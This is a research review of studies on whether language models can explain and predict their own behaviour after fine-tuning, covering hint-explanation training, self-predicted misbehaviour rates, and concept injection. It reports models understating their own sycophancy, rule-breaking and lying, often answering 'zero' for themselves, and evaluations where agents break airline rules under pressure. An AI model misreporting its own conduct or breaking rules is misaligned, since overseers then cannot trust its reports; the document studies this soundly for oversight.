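Nobody had trained the GPT-4.1 models to rate their own harmfulness. Developers can train a model to report on itself more reliably, but the correct answers in the training data come from an earlier checkpoint and may go out of date as the weights change. Guo and colleagues trained models, mainly the open Qwen3-8B, on explanations of how an earlier checkpoint behaved. The models ended up explaining their current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour, an effect the researchers call introspective coupling. They use "introspection" only for explanations that fit a model's behaviour, and don't claim that the models are aware of their internal workings.

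The problem goes back to an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B to explain how a hint affected its answers to exam questions. Training raised the share of explanations that were exactly right from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before training, the model said only 8.6% of the time that its answer would change without the hint, but it actually changed about half the time. However, the explanations were scored against the behavior of the original Qwen3-8B, and the copy that gave them had changed during training. Li and colleagues concede that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

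### One question with two correct explanations

Guo and colleagues ask a model how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, called the cue. In their main task, Hint-MMLU, the cue is a line such as "Hint: A" at the end of an MMLU exam question, which suggests a randomly chosen one of the four options. The model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and what it would then answer, but it can't write out any reasoning. An explanation counts as correct only if both parts are right. They find the correct explanation by running the model on the question with and without the hint.

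Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer to B, and this becomes the training label. During training, the model stops following the hint and answers B either way, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer. If the trained model still gives the first explanation, it matches the training label but is wrong about the model's current behavior.

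| Model | Answer with "Hint: A" | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | Would change to B |
| Trained, ignores the hint | B | B | Would not change |
| Trained, new answer without the hint | A | D | Would change to D |
| Trained, new answer with the hint | C | B | Would change to B |

The first two rows are the researchers' example, and the others are invented. In the last row the model's behaviour has changed but the old label is still correct, so labels go out of date more slowly than behaviour drifts. Guo and colleagues measure drift by the share of questions on which the model's answers with and without the cue both match the original model's.

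They trained separate models on two more tasks. One uses about 25,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Its cue is an instruction that presents the post as someone else's story, because a sycophantic model may judge more kindly when the story seems to be the user's own. The other task is about refusals, and its cue describes the user, for instance as a certified sex-education teacher or as an assistant at a children's homework club. The model has to explain whether it would refuse the request without that description.

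### The training objective

Training on explanations alone would let the model's ordinary answers drift freely. Guo and colleagues therefore add a term that holds them close to the original model's answers:

L = E[−ln p(e | q)] + λ × E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

Here p is the probability that the current model assigns, p₀ is the probability that the original model assigned, and E is an average over training examples. The first term is the usual training loss, where q is a question about the effect of a cue and e is the explanation that was correct for the original model. In the second term, x is an ordinary prompt and y is an answer to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the original's and is zero when they are identical. λ sets the weight of this term and is 1 in the main experiments.

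This behavioural regulariser penalises drift without forbidding it. The divergence is the sum of p₀ ln(p₀/p) over the possible answers, where p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and p is the current model's. Suppose the original model gave B a probability of 60% and A 40%, and training reverses the two. The penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08, and the model's preferred answer has flipped. If the original gave B 90% and training lowers this to 70%, the penalty is higher, at about 0.12, but the answer is still B. Near-ties can therefore flip for a small penalty. Some answers will change despite the regulariser, and these cases show whether the explanations describe the model's original behaviour or its current behaviour.

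### Which behaviour the explanations matched

On held-out questions in all three tasks, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the original model's. Where the correct explanation differed between the two, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on Hint-MMLU, 82% on the Reddit posts and 63% on refusals.

On Hint-MMLU, the explanations matched the current model on about 88% of questions and the original on 78.5%. Given this 9.5-point gap and the 79% figure, the correct explanations for the two models must have differed on only about 12% to 16% of the held-out questions, or roughly 170 to 230 of them. That is enough to rule out chance, but the result comes from a model that still behaved much as it had before.

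The lower figure for refusals has at least two likely causes. First, the correct explanation depends on a second model's judgment of whether a free-form reply was a refusal, which adds noise. Second, the original model's refusals hardly depended on who the user was. Removing the user's description so rarely made it start refusing that the trained model never learned to give that explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this a general limit of the method, because there is nothing to learn from a model that behaves the same with and without the cue.

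Without the regulariser, the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. In the Hint-MMLU training runs, the share of questions on which the answers with and without the hint both stayed the same settled at about 86% with the regulariser and fell to about 54% without it. Most of the drop came in the first 1,000 training steps, and almost all of it was in the answers given with the hint. Training the model to explain how it responded to hints had changed its responses, but its explanations still described the old ones.

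To check whether the regularised model's new behaviour was just easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of that behaviour. The copy's explanations matched the behaviour on 78.5% of questions, about 10 points below the regularised model's score on itself, even though the regularised model had trained on outdated labels.

This control also bears on the argument that a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself. The fresh copy began from the same weights as the model it was explaining, and the researchers kept its behaviour close to that model's, so a strong resemblance was not enough. One could reply that nothing resembles a model as closely as the model itself. The fresh copy also explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour in its labels.

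Guo and colleagues repeated the Hint-MMLU experiment on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. All four explained their current behaviour better than their earlier behaviour.

### Whether the answer and the explanation share a computation

One explanation for the effect is that the model learns to explain its answer by reusing the computation that produces it. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They paired questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. To find out which activations mattered, they copied the activation at each layer and text position from one question's run into the other's and measured how much the answer shifted. They did the same while the model was explaining itself, since the explanation prompt contains the whole question.

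They scored each copy by the normalised logit difference:

NLD = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible output before converting scores into probabilities. If the logit is 2 in the run that receives the activation, 10 in the run that supplies it and 6 after the copy, the NLD is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. An NLD of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the other run's output.

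In the regularised model, the activations that most affected the answer also most affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model, which had no explanation training. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that models with accurate self-reports use some of the same weights for choosing and reporting.

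The correlation of 0.89 is for the answer the model gives with the hint, which it can compute from the prompt as it stands. An explanation also has to state what the model would answer without the hint, and the evidence for that part is weaker. Guo and colleagues found that explanations and hint-free answers moved together only when activations were copied from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't. In the opposite direction, the answer shifted without a matching shift in the explanation. The largest effects were also about half the size, roughly 0.2 instead of 0.4. The comparison is noisier because the activations came from the ends of two different prompts, and the researchers don't explain the asymmetry.

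### How wrong the labels can be

Guo and colleagues propose that a model's explanations follow its current behaviour when the training labels stay mostly correct as the model changes. They tested this on Hint-MMLU in several ways, and not all of the results support it.

The first test varied λ, the strength of the regulariser, over five orders of magnitude. Explanations matched current behaviour better once λ reached about 0.005, the same point at which the model's behaviour began to stay close to the original's. Larger values made little further difference. A weak regulariser is therefore enough, but because the labels describe the original model, this test can't show whether the model has to stay close to the original or only to the labels.

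To separate the effect of closeness to the labels from that of closeness to the original model, the researchers generated new labels at every training step. With probability ν, the label correctly described the model's current behaviour, and otherwise it was a random wrong answer. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations fitted current behaviour better than original behaviour. At 60% or below, they fitted neither. The model's behaviour matched the original's on only about half the questions at every value of ν, so closeness to the labels mattered more.

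The 70% threshold depends on the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, which the researchers set five times higher than in their other experiments. At the usual rate, even very noisy labels barely lowered the accuracy of the explanations, so no threshold would have been visible. The correct labels in this test described the current model, so any learning from them would make the explanations favour current behaviour. The more informative result is that the model tolerated up to 30% noise.

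Labels from another model are a harder test of the idea. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen3-8B's labels with explanations that were correct for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Qwen's behaviour stayed about 80% the same and didn't move towards Llama's. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than either set of labels, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

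Agreement of 53% is well below 70%, so the threshold can't be a general requirement. The learning rate may account for the difference, since this experiment used the usual lower one. Another plausible but untested explanation is that Llama's labels were more orderly than random noise. On questions where both models behaved alike, the labels trained Qwen to report its own behaviour, and on the rest it had no easy way to work out Llama's answer. Reporting its own behaviour would then be the simplest rule that fits most of the labels, and Qwen would have to memorise the exceptions one by one.

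The learning-rate sweep counts directly against the researchers' hypothesis. They trained at six rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. At the lowest rate, the explanations showed no preference for current behaviour. As the rate rose, the model drifted further from the checkpoint its labels described. Under the hypothesis, this drift should have weakened the effect, but the gap between the two scores widened. Guo and colleagues suggest that large weight changes may lead the model to build its explanations from the computation it already uses for its answers.

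The gap may widen partly because the model drifts. All of the gap comes from questions where the current and original explanations differ, and a model that drifts further has more of them. Suppose the explanations match current behaviour on 80% of these questions and the original on 10%. The gap is 7 points if these questions are a tenth of the total and 21 points if they are three tenths, although the model is no better at explaining its current behaviour. Dividing the gap by the amount of drift, as the researchers do for their training curves, would correct for this. But drift alone doesn't produce the gap, since the model without the regulariser drifted most and its explanations matched the original more often than its current behaviour.

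The results also depended on the LoRA adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it adds, and the hypothesis doesn't predict that either. With ranks from 32 to 80, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour no better than its original behaviour, or matched the original slightly better, even though the behaviour had drifted. They began to match current behaviour better at rank 96, and the difference grew up to rank 256, the largest tested. Many developers fine-tune with small adapters to save money, and they may get out-of-date explanations.

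The conference abstract by Guo and colleagues states that the effect occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. The full paper omits "only" and lists both the learning rate and adapter size as unexplained.

### Training mixed with other data

In ordinary development, a model would learn to explain itself while learning many other things. Guo and colleagues imitated this by adding data that changed the model's answers but contained no explanations.

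They first wrote multiple-choice questions about an invented science, such as which "microphase" a fictional classification assigns to a "sorvian crystal", so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. The training mixture contained Hint-MMLU explanations and the answers to one set of invented questions, but no explanations for any invented question. The model then explained how a hint affected its answers on that set with 90.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.8% on another set whose answers were also left out of training. A model trained only on Hint-MMLU did no better than chance at explaining the behaviour of the model trained on the mixture.

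The 79.8% is more informative because a model could recall the answers it had learned for the first set as stored facts and work out a hint's effect from them. It had no learned answers to recall for the second set. Its answers without the hint were spread almost evenly over the four options, so an outside observer would have had little evidence to use.

The second set does have a shortcut. On questions with no true answer, the model followed the hint, so "my answer would change" was correct about three quarters of the time, and wrong only when the hint matched the answer it would have given anyway. But the explanation also has to give the hint-free answer, which the shortcut doesn't supply. When the original model was given a few worked examples and asked to explain its own behaviour on these questions, it named the right hint-free answer only 23.8% of the time. When it was wrong, it had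 usually given the hinted answer. The trained model gave exact explanations on nearly 80% of the unseen questions, which is therefore good evidence that it was working out its own current answer.

The researchers then used more realistic data. They combined Hint-MMLU explanations with real conversations between users and chatbots, or with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer, a style that makes models more sycophantic. They combined the refusal explanations with general web text, or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four mixtures the model's behaviour drifted, and its explanations matched its current behaviour better than the original model's. The model also explained its own behaviour better than a second model did, which had the same explanation training but none of the extra data. This comparison shows that the explanations had changed along with the behaviour,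 and weren't only matching it on questions where nothing had changed.

The loss of general ability was mostly small. With refusal explanations and web text, however, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 87.3% to 82.6%, and the TruthfulQA score fell from 54.5% to 47.8%.

### How far the hint task generalises

Each model in these experiments was trained and tested on a single kind of cue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, consider such settings too narrow because the researcher knows in advance which part of the prompt matters and what it might affect. They cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 points on hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

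Karvonen and colleagues instead use an AI agent to look for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users and then edit the prompts until it finds a cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They trained models to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. This also improved the models' predictions about hints, which the training had not included.

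The same study found no sign of privileged access. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on data about themselves and on data about the other, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with hints. After the same training, Qwen3-8B's explanations of itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama's explanations of Qwen were exactly right 58.1% of the time. A hint explanation has to name a particular answer, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about how often something happens over many replies, which is closer to the rates that Blandfort and Pawar argue no single computation contains. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Qwen also beat Llama at the yes-or-no part of the hint task.

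If another model can predict a behaviour as well as the model itself can, the model's explanations of that behaviour may reflect an update only to the extent that any observer would expect the change. Almost all the evidence that explanations keep up with changes in behaviour comes from tasks with short, definite answers.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a broader system whose labels can also go out of date as the model changes. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether the assistant had lied or flattered the user, in an "observer" role separate from the user and assistant roles. The labels came from the original assistant, and the researchers kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original by regularly training it to match the original's output probabilities.

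The observer's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a conversation containing the misconduct than to one without it. It was 0.907 on conversations with the original assistant and 0.899 on conversations with the assistant after training. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing the assistant's weights seems to help the observer.

The small drop suggests that the observer hadn't fallen far behind the assistant, but the comparison is a weak test of drift. Both scores are averages over whole sets of conversations, so they don't isolate the cases where the old and new assistants behaved differently. The drop could also come from changes in the test conversations, which the researchers regenerated with the new assistant. They suggest taking labels from the current assistant during training but didn't try this. They also didn't test models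 after further fine-tuning.

### Training alongside or training afterwards

Whenever Guo and colleagues added other data, they kept the explanation labels and the regulariser on the original task in the same run. They report no experiment, in the main text or the appendices, in which explanation training stops and the model then learns something else. Their results therefore show that explanations can keep up with other changes as those changes happen, but not that a model which has learned to explain itself will still do so accurately after its next update.

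The difference matters because continued explanation training can repair damage as it occurs. If the extra data began to break the link between the model's answers and its explanations, the explanations would become wrong even on the many questions where the old labels were still correct. The training loss would rise, and the next steps would restore the link. Training without explanations does not make this correction, so ordinary forgetting could weaken the link.

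The failure without the regulariser doesn't quite show that later updates would leave explanations describing old behaviour, because in that experiment outdated labels kept pulling the explanations towards the original model throughout training. A later update would have no labels, so nothing would keep the explanations tied to the old behaviour. If the explanations draw on the computation behind the answer, as the patching results suggest, they might follow the new behaviour for some time before they degrade.

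The missing experiment would take little compute, since most of the existing training runs took less than eight hours on at most two processors. Researchers could continue training an explanation-trained model on the warmer replies alone and score its explanations at several points. They would need to compare the explanations with the original model, the explanation-trained model and the current one, because an outdated explanation could describe either of the two earlier checkpoints. A parallel run that kept the explanation labels would show how much continued explanation training contributes, and so whether a developer has to repeat it at every update.

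The closest existing evidence is an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who first trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers and then changed those answers. The ability to predict itself survived a small update but not larger ones.

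## Training a model on its own behavioural record

Models' explanations can keep up with a change in their behaviour, but almost all the evidence comes from questions about one answer at a time. Developers usually want to know something broader, such as how often a model gives in to pushy users. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict such rates in their own behaviour, then fine-tuned four models on records of that behaviour. Before the fine-tuning, the models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models themselves. The fine-tuning improved the descriptions, but it also changed the behaviour in the records.

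### Predicted rates and measured rates

The researchers used nine evaluations and divided each into conditions. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, and each condition was 20 questions from one exam subject. In another evaluation, the model worked as an airline's booking agent while a simulated customer pressed it to break the rules, and the researchers measured how often it made a forbidden change. Others covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and blackmail.

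The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models. The researchers ran the first three both with and without reasoning and counted each setting separately, for a total of twelve entries.

For each evaluation, the researchers correlated a model's predicted rates with its measured rates across the conditions. The correlation measures whether the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones. If a model gives in 10%, 20% and 40% of the time in three subjects and predicts 50%, 60% and 80%, it scores 1, the maximum, although every prediction is 40 points too high. A model that predicts the same number for every condition scores 0. The researchers dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the behaviour never varied or the measurements were too noisy.

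The models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, and again after seeing the exact test questions. In both cases the researchers also asked them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", to find out how much the results depended on the question being about the model itself. The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

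| Source of the prediction | From a description | From the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The 0.35 is partly an effect of averaging, which cancels out the errors of individual models. For a fairer, one-to-one comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The models' predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

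A record of past behaviour was also no more useful to the model it described than to other models. When a model was given its own measured rates on some conditions, its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading records, so the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's.

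On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the larger models' self-reports beat those of the smaller models by only 0.02. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement with scale remains possible.

### Whether the generic question is really generic

A model might answer a question about AI agents in general by working out what it would do itself. Its answer would then depend on self-knowledge, so equal scores on general questions and questions about itself would not be evidence against self-knowledge.

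Blandfort and Pawar found a hint of self-simulation when they showed models the exact exam questions and asked them to predict another, named model's score. The predictions correlated at 0.28 with the predicting model's own results and at only 0.21 with the named model's. Reading a question seems to trigger the model's own processing, whichever model the question is about, which is roughly what self-simulation would involve. But this result comes from the data the researchers used to tune their methods. On the final test data, the self-advantage for exam scores was only 0.03.

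The one-to-one comparison addresses the objection better than any change of wording. If a model were using knowledge of itself, its predictions would fit its own behaviour best, however the researchers phrased the question. The actual predictions fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well.

The predictions show some sign of specific knowledge. After the researchers statistically removed what the other models' average behaviour could predict, the predictions from exact test questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, mostly from the sycophancy and demographic bias evaluations. This correlation is an upper limit on self-knowledge, because a model that was only good at reading the questions would also produce it.

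In the tests where models act as agents, the exact test questions showed only the opening of a long interaction, so poor predictions there may reflect how hard the rest is to foresee. The single-question evaluations are therefore cleaner evidence.

### Lower rates for "you"

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted better results than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Seeing the exact questions reduced the difference to 9 points. On exam accuracy, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

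Part of the reason seems to be that models answer "would you" questions with a statement of policy. In a separate wording experiment, 72% of individual answers were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when the same question was about a typical AI assistant. Models also denied the misconduct more strongly when it was described more plainly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 0.75 for one kind of cheating, but 0 when the researchers described it as picking the wrong answer for points.

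The generic question is only a partial remedy. Its answers were less biased than self-reports, with an average error of −0.07 compared with −0.19. But the average size of the error, ignoring direction, was slightly larger, at 0.27 compared with 0.25.

If a model always denies misconduct, its self-reports won't show when an update makes it worse. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate at which a model breaks a rule from 5% to 40%, and the model predicts 0% both times. Its prediction error grows from 5 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4.1 did rate itself as harmful after training on bad data, so a large enough change in behaviour can change the self-report, but smaller changes may not.

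### Accuracy that can change without any self-knowledge

Suppose a developer measures a correlation of 0.24 between a model's self-reports and its behaviour, and wants to know whether it survives an update. If the correlation comes from a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, it doesn't reflect self-knowledge, and it will rise if the update makes the model's behaviour more typical of AI assistants and fall if the update makes it less typical.

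Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on its own behavioural record and tested its self-reports on DiscrimEval. This evaluation measures whether a model's decisions on matters such as loans and parole depend on the applicant's demographic group. After fine-tuning, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose from 0.00 to 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose by 0.12, because fine-tuning had made Gemma more like them. The researchers subtracted this increase, which left a self-specific gain of 0.29. When they trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its own individual answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, the same subtraction left no gain.

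The subtraction is crude because the result also rises when other models get worse at predicting the trained model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's self-specific gain of 0.14 comes mostly from this effect, since its self-reports improved by only 0.04 while the other models' predictions of it worsened by 0.10. The study also lists gains for Llama and Qwen2.5-72B on DiscrimEval, although another of its tables leaves both out of this evaluation because their behaviour was too noisy to score.

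A developer can avoid the problem by measuring the self-advantage before and after the update. The self-advantage is how much better a model's reports fit its own behaviour than they fit other models' behaviour. If the model has an advantage before the update, a smaller one afterwards would show that it had lost some of its self-knowledge.

### What happened when models learned their own record

To give models something specific to learn, Blandfort and Pawar chose a tendency that differs between models, the habit of agreeing. They measured it with yes-or-no questions published by Anthropic, which cover 151 categories of behaviour. Answering "yes" displays the behaviour in some questions, and answering "no" displays it in others. A model that displays a behaviour 70% of the time when that means saying "yes" and 50% of the time when it means saying "no" has a gap of 0.20. Models displayed the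 behaviours at similar overall rates, but their gaps barely correlated, so a general picture of AI assistants would be little help in predicting a model's gaps.

Each training example contained a few questions from one group, followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured for that model, such as 83. They held out 40 categories, and after training they measured each model's behaviour again and compared its predicted gaps with both its old and new behaviour.

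| Model | Average change in the gap | Original model's match to its own behaviour | Trained model's match to the old behaviour | Trained model's match to its new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

All four models became better at predicting their own gaps in categories they had not trained on. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour at 0.95 and its new behaviour at 0.85, so a developer who scored it against the training record would have overestimated its self-knowledge. The behaviour of Gemma and DeepSeek barely changed, so their two scores are almost the same, and we can't tell from them which behaviour the models were describing.

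Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama changed most and partly describes the model it used to be, but their table shows that its self-reports match its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. If Llama's two scores are swapped in the table, the results for all four models fit the text, and the mismatch between self-reports and new behaviour grows with the size of the change. If the scores are correct, Llama's self-reports followed its new behaviour after training on an outdated record. Until someone checks this, only Qwen is firm evidence that a model learned to describe its earlier self.

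The correlations could also hide errors. If training lowered every gap by 0.10 and the model kept reporting the old gaps, its reports would still correlate perfectly with its new behaviour. The average difference between predicted and measured gaps would show this error.

### Repeating the training

An obvious response is to measure the trained model and train again on the new record. The researchers write this as a map:

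G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M))

M₀ is the original model, and G(M) is the result of fine-tuning M₀ on a record of model M's behaviour. The first round gives M₁ = G(M₀), the second gives M₂ = G(M₁), and so on. Each round starts from M₀, so weight changes from earlier rounds don't accumulate. A fixed point is a model M* for which G(M*) = M*. Fine-tuning M₀ on the record of M* produces M*, so the record the model has learned also accurately describes its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round.

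Whether further rounds would help depends on how strongly the record affects behaviour. Suppose a model initially gives in to users 60% of the time, and training always teaches it to report the rate in its record exactly. If the model gives in f(x)% of the time after training on a record of x%, its report is wrong by the difference between f(x) and x.

In the first hypothetical case, the record has a mild effect, f(x) = 30 + 0.4x. In the second, a model whose record shows it giving in more than half the time then gives in only 30% of the time, while a model with a record of 50% or less then gives in 70% of the time.

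| Round | Mild effect: reported rate | Actual rate | Error | Threshold effect: reported rate | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 54 | 51.6 | 2.4 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 1.0 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 0.4 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

With the mild effect, each round cuts the error to 40% of its previous size, and the model settles at 50%, because 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. With the threshold effect, the model switches between 30% and 70% forever, and after the first round its report is always off by 40 percentage points. More training can't help, because training on any record changes the model's behaviour so that the record is no longer accurate.

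Even when a correct record exists, repeatedly measuring the model's rate and training on the result may not reach it. If training on a record of x% produces an actual rate of f(x)%, where f(x) = 130 − 1.5x, a record of 52% would be true. But starting from a record of 60%, the actual rate goes to 40%, then 70%, then 25%, with a larger error each time. A developer could fix this by training on the average of the last record and the newly measured rate. The records would then be 60%, 50%, 52.5% and 51.9%, approaching 52%. Averaging wouldn't help in the threshold case, where no true record exists.

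Researchers have studied similar loops outside language models, under the name performative prediction, where a prediction changes the thing it predicts. In the framework of *Performative Prediction* (2020), a model is stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a single stable point:

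ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model's weights change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The quantity εβ/γ corresponds to the 0.4 in the mild case, and the errors shrink if it is below 1. The theorem assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl, so it gives no guarantee for language models, whose loss does not have that shape. Jumps caused by thresholds also break its assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes an example with no stable point and notes that such jumps are common when people act on whether a prediction passes a cut-off.

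A developer can't tell from one round which case applies, because it shows only the size of the first change, not the effect of training on a different record. A second round would give a first estimate of that effect. In the mild case the rate falls by 6 points and then by 2.4, a ratio of 0.4. In the threshold case it falls by 30 points and then rises by 40. The easiest case would be a ratio near zero, meaning that training on any numbers shifts behaviour by about the same amount. One more measurement and one more round would then be enough.

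### Why explanations followed drift and Qwen's rates did not

The map assumes that a model reports whatever its record contains. But Guo and colleagues found that models trained on an earlier checkpoint's explanations still described their own current behaviour better than the checkpoint's. If such a model trained on a record of 60% and its behaviour dropped to 54%, it would report close to 54%, with no need for a second round.

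The training methods may explain much of the difference. The effect Guo and colleagues found depended on an extra term that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original's, and the effect disappeared with most smaller LoRA adapters. Blandfort and Pawar describe plain fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on the records, with no such term. The explanation experiments would therefore lead us to expect Qwen's lag, whatever the model was learning to report. Repeating the rate training with the extra term would test this and should also reduce the drift.

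The scoring also differs. The clearest evidence on explanations comes from questions where the old and new behaviour disagree, whereas a correlation over 40 categories mixes categories that changed a lot with ones that hardly changed.

Blandfort and Pawar prefer their own explanation, that a single answer is present in one forward pass (one run of the input through the model's layers) but a rate across many situations is not. On this account, training can only make the model memorise a number, which would stay the same when the behaviour changed.

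Their best evidence comes from a second kind of training. They trained four models on 30,000 questions about properties of the models' own next answers, then tested them on new questions of that kind and on the broader evaluations of rates.

| Model | Accuracy on its own single answers, before → after | Correlation of self-reported rates with behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
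| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single answers but improved little, if at all, at describing their habits. Showing them the exact test questions made little difference, with changes between −0.07 and +0.05. A high score on single answers is therefore poor evidence that a model knows its general tendencies. Training on rates also improved some self-reports but did not consistently improve results on the other evaluations.

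The narrowness shows that the two abilities are separate in practice, but not that models store rates as memorised numbers. The trained models predicted their gaps well in 40 categories left out of training, which a list of memorised numbers would not cover. The models may have filled in the missing numbers from similar categories, or learned something more general about when they tend to agree.

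Some general tendencies also seem to be present in a single pass. Wang and colleagues found that adding one direction to a model's activations could make it choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking. That direction acts in every pass, so a model could in principle read it at any time. Plunkett and colleagues' models likewise reported random preference weights that no single choice could reveal. A rate like "how often I give in to pushback on chemistry questions" is different, because it depends on how the pushback interacts with what the model knows about each question. The useful distinction may therefore be between a steady influence on every answer and a total that can be found only by counting answers.

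Wang and Plunkett and their colleagues implanted the habits they studied through fine-tuning, while the habits in the nine evaluations developed in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's activations did not help predict how natural behaviours would change when someone edited the prompt, although earlier studies had used such tools to uncover implanted quirks. They point out that an implanted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, while some detail of the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour. If models read their own activations in a similar way, they may report deliberate changes more easily than the incidental drift that follows an ordinary update.

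The self-prediction results in the same study count against the forward-pass account. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model was no better at predicting its own behaviour than a second model with the same training was at predicting it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, was about as accurate. By the forward-pass account, the model should have had an advantage, at least where the behaviour begins early in the reply, because each question concerned a single conversation. A question about a single prompt is apparently not enough to give a model privileged access.

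Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests of their account but ran none of them. One would show a model all the questions in a condition and ask for the overall rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. If the model's difficulty is adding up, the second method should work better, although both give it the same information. Another test would have the model write its answer before making a prediction from it. The most direct test would train a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers. If the probe failed, the rates would probably be absent from any single pass, and a developer would have to measure them again after each update. If it succeeded, the model would have the information and lack only a way to report it, which training might supply.

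## Detecting planted concepts at successive stages of post-training

Nobody yet knows whether a model's activations contain information about how often it behaves in a given way, so a model that misreports these rates may not have had that information. Tests with planted concepts avoid this problem because the experimenters put the concept into the activations. If a model's score on such a test changes after an update, either its ability to notice the concept or its willingness to report it has changed.

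### How researchers plant a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the best-known version of the test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told a model that he could inject "thoughts" into its neural network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make a thought about a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He multiplied the resulting vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its answer.

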